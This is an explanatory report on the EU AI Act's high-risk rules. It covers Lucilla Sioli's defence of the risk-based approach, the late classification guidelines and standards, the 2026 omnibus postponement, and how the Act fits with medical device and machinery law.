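# Lucilla Sioli on high-risk AI and how the EU AI Act applies across sectors

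## Which AI systems count as high-risk, and how does Sioli defend the approach?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for a larger group of uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and adds few or no requirements for the rest. Systems in the larger group are called high-risk. They include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams, and AI inside products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the AI omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and gave companies more time to meet the high-risk requirements.

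Lucilla Sioli is an economist with doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and has worked for the European Commission, the EU's executive, since 1997, according to IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, an official biography. Berlucchi, in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, credits her with leading the work on the Act while she was the Commission's director for artificial intelligence and digital industry. In June 2024 she became the first director of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and coordinates the Act's implementation. Kroet's Euronews article, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, put the office's planned staff at 140. The Wikipedia article *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists her in the post as of 2026 but doesn't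 give a month, so whether she still held it in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

Sioli has made few recorded remarks on high-risk systems. The fullest are in *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), the transcript of an August 2025 interview by Laura Caroli for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices that pose an unacceptable risk, including social scoring. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only under certain conditions. The rules for limited-risk systems mainly require transparency, so chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine. All other systems pose minimal or no risk.

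General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, fall outside these risk levels. They can do many tasks, and companies build them into many systems. The models' makers have their own duties, regardless of what others later do with the models.

The law refers throughout to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission gives the example of a CV-screening tool. The tool's developer is the provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer.

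### Article 6, step by step

Article 6 classifies AI systems as high-risk based on either the product they belong to or the use their provider intends.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. First, the system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require a third party to carry out the product's conformity assessment, a check before sale or use that the product meets the legal requirements. The independent organisations that member states designate for this work are called notified bodies. An AI safety component is therefore not high-risk by this route if the manufacturer may check the product alone. Before the July 2026 amendment, Annex I listed 20 laws, covering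 products such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, and through sector law to those in Section B.

Much of the high-risk classification depends on how "safety component" is defined. The European Union narrowed the definition in the omnibus, arguing that the old one risked covering too many systems. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that keeps a surgical robot's arm from cutting too deep would have a safety function, but software in the same regulated machine that only shortens the wait between operations would not.

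The use route, in Article 6(2), runs through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the particular uses Annex III names. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation draft from May, give many examples of what is and isn't covered. The list includes software that estimates whether a person will repay a loan, but not software that does the same for a company from its balance sheet. It also includes picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database,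 but not matching a traveller's face to the photo in their own passport.

A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human signs off on its output. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems. The exemption covers only those classed as high-risk because of their use, and a provider needs to satisfy just one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for. It may improve work a person has already finished, such as a drafted text. It may look for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's marking becoming inconsistent, as long as no completed assessment changes without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for a later assessment, such as indexing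 files. In all four cases, the system does not materially influence the decision. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The provider makes this judgement itself. Under the draft guidelines, which predate the omnibus, it must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

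An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for an exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for odd patterns in a firm's past hiring decisions. Such a tool would normally qualify for an exemption, but this one is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk if Annex III doesn't cover it, as with a system that recommends shoes to shoppers.

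A provider whose system is high-risk must manage its risks throughout its life, train and test it on data of adequate quality, write technical documentation, make the system log events automatically, supply instructions, allow for effective human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also complete a conformity assessment, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products and AI systems on the market and can order corrections. Harmonised standards, technical standards requested by the Commission, are supposed to make this easier because a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell workers before using such a system on them. The omnibus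 delayed all these duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The use route applies because Annex III covers AI for recruiting and selecting people, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The product route doesn't apply because the software is not a toy, a medical device or any other product under Annex I. At this stage, it makes no difference that the recruiter can ignore the ranking.

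The tool is high-risk, and the company could not claim an exemption. Scoring applicants is a value judgement, so the task is not narrowly procedural. No human has yet assessed the candidates, so the tool is not improving finished work or checking past decisions. The ranking is not preparatory either, because it is itself an evaluation of each candidate. Discussing a very similar tool, the European Commission points out that the scores are a primary input to the decision and that the tool could rank women or people with disabilities lower. Even if an exemption did fit, estimating from someone's CV how well they would do a job looks very much like profiling, which would make the tool high-risk anyway.

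A tool that only converts the CVs into a common file format gets the same result at the first two steps, since it involves no Annex I product but is used in recruitment. The result differs at the third step because, under the Commission's draft, converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories without weighing them may count as preparatory work. The converter also doesn't evaluate anyone, so it isn't profiling, and its provider can claim the exemption.

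The draft also exempts a system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. (It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, an error that the final version will presumably correct.) If the supplier adds a feature that lists the most suitable candidates first, the system starts to rank people and loses the exemption. Splitting the product up would not preserve the exemption, because the Commission would classify a converter and a ranking module as a single system if they work together to influence a decision about a person. It would treat linked AI agents the same way.

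Sioli does not discuss the exemptions in the CSIS interview, and Berlucchi reports no comment of hers on them.

### Sioli's case for the approach

Sioli mainly argues that the law regulates how people use AI rather than the technology itself. "The rules are commensurate with the level of risk", she said in a talk at the Catholic University, as reported by Berlucchi, and that level depends on the context in which people use the technology. Her two examples of high risk, hiring and medical devices, illustrate the two routes to high-risk classification in Article 6.

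Berlucchi compares this with the CE mark, which shows that goods sold in Europe meet EU requirements on safety, health and the environment. He makes the comparison in his own voice rather than quoting Sioli, but the European Commission draws a similar link when it writes that classification by intended purpose follows existing product-safety law. The comparison is helpful because in both cases the maker has to show before sale that the product is fit for its purpose. But it has limits, because a hiring tool may treat applicants fairly at one firm and badly at another, whereas a kettle is about as safe in any kitchen. The Commission acknowledges that some risks to fundamental rights only become clear once the context of use is known, which is why public bodies and certain other deployers must make their own assessment.

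The comparison also does not show who does the checking. In the talk, Sioli said that high-risk applications "must be certified" before they reach the market. She was more exact about a year later in the CSIS interview, when she said that the assessment is usually a self-assessment.

Sioli also answered the charge that Europe overregulates by telling Caroli that research and development are exempt. That is right for work done before a system's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to test a high-risk system that way needs an approved test plan and the participants' informed consent.

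She also argued that without a single AI Act, the EU might have 27, one for each member state. It seems to me that this argument is too readily dismissed as a talking point, since Caroli could point to the same worry in the United States, where states were each starting to regulate in their own way. A single law still leaves some questions to member states. Annex III covers some police, border and biometric systems only where EU or national law permits their use, so a system may be high-risk across the EU but unlawful in part of it.

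These points rest on Sioli's broader claim that there is no trade-off between regulation and innovation, because people will only take up a technology they trust. She blamed Europe's lag in AI on fragmented markets, and cited more than 76 expressions of interest in building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, as evidence of investors' confidence. This evidence is rather weak, because those projects come with public money and the high-risk rules did not yet apply to anyone. Daniele Bellasio, deputy editor of the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*, had raised the opposite worry at the Catholic University event, that strong protection of rights could drive investment to less regulated markets such as China and the United States.

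### Is 90 percent of the market unregulated?

In her most concrete claim, Sioli told Caroli she would say that "90 percent of the artificial intelligence market is not regulated". She named no source, and her phrasing suggests a rough estimate. She also didn't explain whether she was measuring the market by revenue, number of systems on sale or number of companies, which might give very different percentages. For example, a credit-scoring system that every large bank uses is only one system among thousands, but it brings in a lot of revenue.

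The European Commission's own texts are vaguer. It writes on its overview page that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, and in its questions and answers that the majority face no additional legal obligations. A majority could mean 55 percent or 90 percent.

The weaker half of Sioli's claim is "not regulated". Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly not high-risk, but they are subject to transparency duties, which have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. When Sioli gave the interview, Article 4 of the Act also required all providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The omnibus softened this into a duty to take measures that support such knowledge, but did not limit it to high-risk systems. Taken literally, then, "not regulated" applied to almost no AI systems. Sioli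 probably meant that about nine in ten AI systems escape the heavy requirements, which may well be true, though nothing in the interview establishes it.

Any estimate of the share of AI systems that count as high-risk would also change, because classification depends on intended purpose. A language model used to summarise meetings falls outside Annex III, but the same model falls within it when a provider sells it for ranking job applicants. The Commission's draft interprets employment broadly, to include targeted job advertisements and platforms that rank self-employed tradespeople for customers. That would raise the share, while the narrower definition of a safety component would lower it.

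Sioli's 90 percent figure is of limited comfort to a company with a borderline system. The company has to work through Article 6 to find out whether the system is high-risk, and if it relies on an exemption, it has to document why. The maker of the CV converter would presumably be among the 90 percent but would still have to do that paperwork.

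## Why did the guidelines and the high-risk rules come late?

Companies preparing for the high-risk rules expected European Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and harmonised standards on how to meet the requirements, but both came late. In July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to start, the EU postponed those rules.

In the CSIS interview almost a year earlier, on 28 August 2025, Laura Caroli had asked Sioli about rumours of a delay. Sioli answered that the high-risk rules are "based on the use of standards". Before selling a system, a company has to show that it has dealt with matters such as data governance, human oversight and robustness, and standards make this easier. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were writing the standards, and companies from all over the world were taking part.

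Sioli said some companies were asking for a postponement because they didn't think the standards would be ready. The Commission was still assessing this and would report back "very, very soon". The date is part of the law, so the Commission could only propose a new one, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, would decide. Sioli hinted that the Commission would propose a new date when she added that "the proposal of the Commission should come relatively soon", since it needed a proposal only if it wanted to change the date.

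### Late standards

Sioli did not mention how late the standards already were. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a page by the European Parliament's research service. The two organisations missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed that too. Sioli spoke shortly before the second deadline. She described the end of August as the date by which the organisations had to report their progress, which sounds much milder than a second deadline for the standards themselves.

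Andrews reported in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that their next target was the end of 2026. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. The rest were still in development that month.

Sioli didn't say why the work was taking so long, and outsiders may struggle to find out. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her office investigates complaints about EU institutions.

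### Late guidelines

Article 6(5) of the AI Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples. The Commission held a first consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. It then missed the February deadline, saying that it was still working through months of feedback and planned to publish a draft by the end of the month. It missed that date too, and a spokesperson would say only that the draft was on a "revised timeline", according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

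The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It first asked for comments by 23 June, then extended the deadline to 23 July, the closing date on its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, says the Commission promised one by the end of the year.

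Sioli has made no known public remark on these guidelines or their delay. Renate Nikolay, deputy director-general of the department that houses the AI Office, gave the Commission's explanation. She told a parliamentary committee on 26 January, a week before the deadline, that "these standards are not ready". She said the omnibus would give the Commission more time to work on guidelines, specifications or standards.

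Nikolay's answer better explains the postponement of the rules than the missing guidelines. CEN and CENELEC write the standards, but the Commission writes the guidelines itself. A company can also find out whether its CV-screening tool is high-risk before anyone has settled how to test it. The only specific reason the Commission gave for the late guidelines was the volume of feedback.

Caroli was less forgiving. She had helped negotiate the Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered it through Parliament. She told Andrews that the guidelines were the one thing the law had fixed from the beginning. In her view, missing the date undermined confidence in the Act and made the Commission look as if it cared more about the omnibus than about its existing duties.

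### What the draft guidelines say

A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The European Commission looks for that purpose in the instructions for use, sales and promotional material, the provider's other statements and the technical documentation. A system can be classified before it is in use.

Suppose a company sells a general office assistant built on a language model. Its terms of service forbid customers from using it to select staff, but its website shows a personnel manager using it to rank applicants. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk, because a disclaimer doesn't help a provider whose marketing promotes the use. The assistant could be high-risk even without that web page. If the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will count those uses as part of the intended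 purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable.

This is awkward because the Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. The draft repeats the distinction and then blurs it for providers who describe their products vaguely. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups complained the draft could bring too many systems, including general-purpose AI, under the high-risk rules. Still, the Commission has a good reason for its approach, because without it a provider could avoid the rules by saying as little as possible about what its product is for.

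A customer can also end up with the provider's duties. If the assistant's maker clearly rules out recruitment in all its material, but a bank sets the assistant up to rank job applicants anyway, the bank has changed the intended purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system.

The same emphasis on purpose explains why human oversight doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in its summary of the draft. If it did, a provider could escape all the Act's other requirements by meeting the one for human oversight.

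Providers can easily pick the wrong exemption for an Annex III system. Secure Privacy distinguishes preparatory tasks from narrow procedural tasks by timing, because the first come before the assessment of a person begins and the second are mechanical steps within it. The exemption for improving finished human work covers polishing the result, but not changing the outcome or someone's legal position. Even a provider that picks the right exemption may have to persuade its customers. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that customers won't buy a system if they disagree with its classification.

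Osborne Clarke was more surprised by the draft's treatment of products. Many companies had read Article 6(1) as excluding any product that the manufacturer may check alone. According to the law firm, the Commission asks whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, and counts a manufacturer's own check as such scrutiny if the procedure requires the manufacturer to apply harmonised standards. If the final version keeps this reading, the product route will cover substantially more systems than the Act's wording suggests.

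Companies can contest any of this, because the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. But the Commission wrote the guidelines for market surveillance authorities as well as for companies, so a provider that departs from them should expect to defend its reasoning.

### From a flexible start date to fixed dates

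The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than three months after Sioli said "very, very soon". It had held a call for evidence in September and October. Several business representatives had asked it to revise the timetable, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need to do so, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Smaller firms mostly wanted guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

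The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and how long would depend on when companies had the means to comply. A countdown would begin once the Commission confirmed that harmonised standards or other suitable tools were available, and the rules would apply from a final date even if that confirmation never came.

| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
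| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

On 13 March 2026, the Council backed fixed dates. Parliament's two responsible committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, after a dispute over machinery and other products had stalled the talks in April. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June that the Council had given its final approval. The official text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White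 & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A spokesperson for Parliament told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the two institutions hoped fixed dates would bring clarity and predictability. That is a fair point, because under the Commission's plan the maker of a recruitment tool might have had only six months' notice. The Commission would also have had to decide when the standards were good enough, and companies and campaigners would surely have fought over that decision.

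Parliament and the Council created this certainty by turning the latest possible dates in the proposal into the only dates. Suppose CEN and CENELEC had met their target of the end of 2026, and the Commission had confirmed on 15 January 2027 that companies had what they needed. Under the proposal, the Annex III rules would then have applied from 15 July 2027, four and a half months earlier than they now will, and the rules for Annex I products from January 2028 rather than August. The fixed dates make planning easier for companies without giving them less time, but they remove the chance that the rules would start protecting people earlier.

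For some systems, the wait will be much longer than 16 months. Under Article 111 of the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A credit-scoring system that a bank buys in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until such a change. Before the omnibus, the cut-off was 2 August 2026. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

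### The dispute over the causes

The regulation's second recital, in the text on the *Digital Omnibus on AI* page, lists two causes, the late standards and the late creation of national bodies to supervise the rules and assess systems. According to the recital, these delays together made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

When Caroli asked Sioli about a delay, Sioli mentioned only the standards. Caroli argues that the missing national authorities mattered more. Standards are voluntary, she says, so a company can comply without them.

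She is right about the legal position, because the duty to comply comes from the Act, not from the standards. Sioli didn't contradict this, since she said the standards are there to "facilitate" the assessment. Earlier in the CSIS interview, she made the same argument about the code of practice for general-purpose models, explaining that companies that don't sign it must still comply and show in other ways that they do.

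The standards are voluntary, but complying without them is harder. Sioli said that companies that choose an alternative to the code of practice will face more questions from the regulator. Similarly, without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool would have to work out for itself what counts as adequate data or suitable accuracy, and the authority might disagree. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but a small one may not be able to. This is presumably why SME United, an association of smaller businesses, wanted the start date to depend on standards and official guidance.

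If a country has not named its market surveillance authority, a provider with a doubtful case can still ask the Commission's AI Act service desk, but it has no national authority to consult or to check its competitors. If an independent body has to assess a system, a shortage of such bodies could keep the product off the market. Nothing in Sioli's account answers this part of Caroli's argument. But most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, and for them the lack of standards was probably the more immediate problem.

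Some members of Parliament suspected a third cause and questioned how much large technology companies had influenced the proposal. It followed months of pressure from the US government to loosen EU rules, as Andrews reported. The timing is suggestive, and Commission representatives had promised only the previous summer to keep to the timetable. But more than 110 EU-based businesses also lobbied for a two-year pause, according to Duball. The standards would have been late even without US pressure. Sioli acknowledged that companies were asking for a postponement, but didn't say which ones or how much their requests mattered.

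### Was the postponement a good idea?

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, called the delay necessary but insufficient. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA also wanted more time, asking for a full year after the standards are in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that became law. Sioli's account supports the view that the delay was necessary, if one accepts that companies need standards. It doesn't show whether the delay was sufficient, because she never said how long companies would need once the standards existed.

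The *Digital Omnibus on AI* briefing notes that the Commission estimated the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. That reason is hard to accept for a change that decides when people gain legal protection, and it means there is no proper estimate of the harm to weigh against the savings.

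Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that the delay would harm consumers, and the European consumer organisation BEUC also objected. Annex III covers credit scoring as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so a biased system can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage or an insurer to charge them more. Data protection law still applies to the personal data in such systems. But until December 2027 the AI Act won't require a provider to test a credit-scoring system for bias or design it for human oversight, and many of the systems sold before then may never have to meet those requirements.

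Sioli did not address this harm, and the delay seems to conflict with her main defence of the Act, that people will take up AI only if they trust it. If the high-risk rules create that trust, postponing them delays it too. She could reply that rules create little trust when companies don't know how to follow them. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the extension reasonable and supported other parts of the omnibus, so a person can accept a later start without opposing the rules.

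If the remaining standards are late again, companies will still have to comply by the new dates unless the Commission proposes another postponement and Parliament and the Council agree to it. Sioli described the same procedure in 2025.

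## How do the high-risk rules fit with product-safety and sectoral law?

Sioli told Caroli in the CSIS interview that the assessment a company makes before selling a high-risk system is "most of the time" a self-assessment. She is right about the sensitive uses in Annex III. The maker of a CV-ranking tool or a credit-scoring system checks its own system against the Act's requirements, and no outside body has to approve it.

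According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, biometrics is the only Annex III area in which notified bodies have a role. This area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or read their emotions. But Article 43(1) lets a provider assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt. Otherwise, the provider must use a notified body, so delays in the standards lead to more outside assessment.

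Sioli's remark fits products less well, because the product route in Article 6(1) covers only products whose own law requires a third-party assessment. Some of these laws still let a manufacturer check the product itself if it follows harmonised standards. The omnibus preserves this option and makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't need a third party just because its product contains high-risk AI. But to use the option, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For example, a toy maker that has standards to follow for every part of a talking doll except the AI would have to get a notified body to assess the doll.

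Sioli gave no figures for how many high-risk systems fall on each side. No known statement of hers covers notified bodies or the overlap between the Act and medical device law. She told Caroli that AI would have a great effect on health care, and that the Commission wanted to remove barriers to its adoption there. The interview took place eleven months before the omnibus changed the rules for machinery, so it doesn't show her view of that change.

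### What a notified body examines

Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a product covered by a law in Section A of Annex I follows the assessment procedure in that law. The AI requirements become part of that assessment, so the AI does not need a separate one. The omnibus added that the assessment must also cover the provider's quality management system.

Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper by the association of notified bodies for medical devices, lists what the Act adds to their work. They must look at human oversight, logging and the protection of fundamental rights, as well as health and safety. They may ask for the data sets the manufacturer used to train, validate and test the system. If the technical documentation doesn't clearly show that the system complies, they may run or commission their own tests. BSI, a notified body, goes further in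 a presentation for manufacturers, saying that it has to carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's.

Team-NB also lists access to source code as a last resort, but the provision it cites, Article 74(13), gives that access to market surveillance authorities. Annex VII of the Act instead lets a notified body ask for access to the trained model when other means have failed.

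### Example: software that looks for cancer

Software that looks for cancer in images of tissue samples is itself a medical device, because the company intends it for diagnosis, so it doesn't matter whether it is also a component of something else. Whether it is high-risk under the AI Act then depends on whether device law requires a notified body. The EU has one regulation for medical devices, the MDR, and another for laboratory tests, the IVDR. According to a Council of the EU document on their reform, both sort devices into four risk classes by intended purpose and inherent risk. The class determines whether the manufacturer needs a notified body. Cancer software almost certainly does, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act too.

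The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators chaired by the Commission, has published guidance for companies in this position. *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) & In vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (MDCG 2025-6, 2025) answers common questions about applying the laws together. It is not binding, and it predates the omnibus, so manufacturers need to check its answers against the amended Act.

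The manufacturer can build the AI requirements into the risk and quality management systems it already runs under device law. Device law requires clinical evidence that the software finds the cancers it is supposed to find. The AI Act also requires that the training images represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software, that the software logs its operation, and that a pathologist can oversee it properly. One notified body then assesses all of this in one procedure.

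Suppose nearly all the training images came from a single hospital. The notified body could notice this when examining the data set and require tests on images from elsewhere. If the results didn't satisfy it, it would need independent images for its own tests, and Team-NB warns that good independent data sets are hard to get. Examining the manufacturer's data may also be difficult, because the notified body and the manufacturer both have to protect patients' privacy.

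The exemption for systems already on the market could spare the manufacturer all this. If one unit is sold before 2 August 2028, later units of the same type and model are exempt until the design changes significantly. But diagnostic software changes often, and Team-NB points out that device law does not formally define "significant change" and that people have argued over the term for years. For many products, how the term is interpreted may matter more than the start date.

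### Are there enough notified bodies?

Manufacturers worry, with reason, that they will have to wait for an assessment. According to the same Council of the EU document, few notified bodies had been designated when the MDR and IVDR took effect, which caused bottlenecks in certification.

In its April 2025 paper, Team-NB feared a repeat. A notified body could apply for a full designation under the AI Act, which would take a long time, or extend its existing designation under device law. Team-NB wanted the second option and was alarmed by talk of ruling it out. It also warned that some member states were late with the national laws that both options need. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that by October the association was saying a shortage could "massively hinder" AI regulation.

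Staffing is another problem. In a discussion reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a speaker named Mathew said notified bodies were competing with other companies for expensive data scientists and machine learning experts. The notified body TÜV SÜD was hiring software and AI specialists and teaching them about medical devices.

The omnibus includes much of what Team-NB asked for. A body designated under a Section A law may also assess compliance with the AI requirements if the authority that designated it has checked certain conditions. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, using a single application where the product law provides for one. It has to apply only once, even if it works under several product laws.

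The regulation's recitals describe notified bodies' temporary power to assess AI as lasting 18 months, so it would end about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to products. But the article sets only a deadline for notified bodies to submit their applications. A body that applied in time but is still waiting for an answer in mid-2028 may therefore not know whether it can continue assessing AI.

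Team-NB's members earn fees from assessments, so they want to be designated quickly. But the early years of the MDR suggest that the association's warning was reasonable. The later start date gives everyone another year to prepare.

### Section B, and a robot that stops for people

The AI Act leaves almost everything to sector law for products in Section B of the annex, such as cars, trains and aircraft. The Act still determines whether their AI is high-risk, lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions, and amends some of the sector laws. But its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take them "into account" when it writes detailed rules. An AI system in a Section B product can therefore be high-risk even though its maker has none of the usual duties until sector law imposes them.

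The omnibus moved machinery to Section B, which now lists nine laws, leaving eleven in Section A. An industrial robot, for example, may have a camera system that detects people and stops the arm before it hits them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. The camera system is a safety component even under the omnibus's narrower definition, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. If machinery law requires a third party to assess it, it is also high-risk.

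The robot might have a second AI system that plans the arm's movements to save time. Saving time is not a safety function, but the omnibus also treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The planner therefore counts if a fault in it could swing the arm into a worker. This makes the change smaller than it appears, and it mainly helps makers of software that can fail harmlessly, such as a program that counts finished parts.

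Team-NB had read the old definition as covering any AI that forms part of a medical device, since a malfunction could always endanger someone, though it preferred a more pragmatic reading. The omnibus now rules out part of that reasoning, because an AI system doesn't have a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product. It also excludes products that need a third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. But companies and authorities can still disagree about when a failure "would endanger" people.

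Before the omnibus, the robot's maker faced both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation for the camera system. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and already covers software, autonomous systems and AI. Now nearly all the technical requirements will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add the AI requirements to it through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for Section A products. Until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards.

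The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The omnibus does not require the Commission to include deployers' duties. A factory that installs the robot would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee the camera system, although workplace safety law may require something similar.

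The new requirements will cover health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. This difference may matter less for machines, where discrimination can also be a safety problem. For example, if a machine's camera is worse at detecting workers with dark skin, it puts them in danger, so a safety rule can address the problem.

EUROGIP says lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Timing matters too, because if the acts are late, the maker of a new robot will have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements until they arrive. Delay is a real possibility, since the Commission has already missed its deadline for the classification guidelines.

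### The dispute of April 2026

Parliament had wanted to do the same for all the product laws in Section A, and voted on 26 March 2026 to move them to Section B, according to IPN's summary of the amendments, *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). In a negotiating paper of 17 April, the Council of the EU (2026) noted that this "radical change in the regulatory architecture" had no support among the member states. The Council named machinery, medical devices, toys and lifts among the sectors affected.

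The deal that ended the dispute moved only machinery. The omnibus cites the "specific nature" of machinery as the reason, but does not explain how machinery such as robots differs from other products such as lifts. A better reason may be that the Machinery Regulation is new and already covers AI.

The other sectors got a more limited concession. Where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act, the Commission can limit that requirement, provided that the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to avoid duplicate work.

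### Should medical devices follow machinery?

In its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the device manufacturers' association MedTech Europe complained that the Council's position had prevailed and called the revision of the MDR and IVDR "the critical vehicle" for the remaining concerns. The Commission had started that revision on 16 December 2025, less than a month after proposing the omnibus. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend Annex I of the AI Act so that device law, rather than the Act, would set the AI requirements for medical devices.

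MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for the move with an example similar to the cancer software above. The maker of such software must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat all this without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check".

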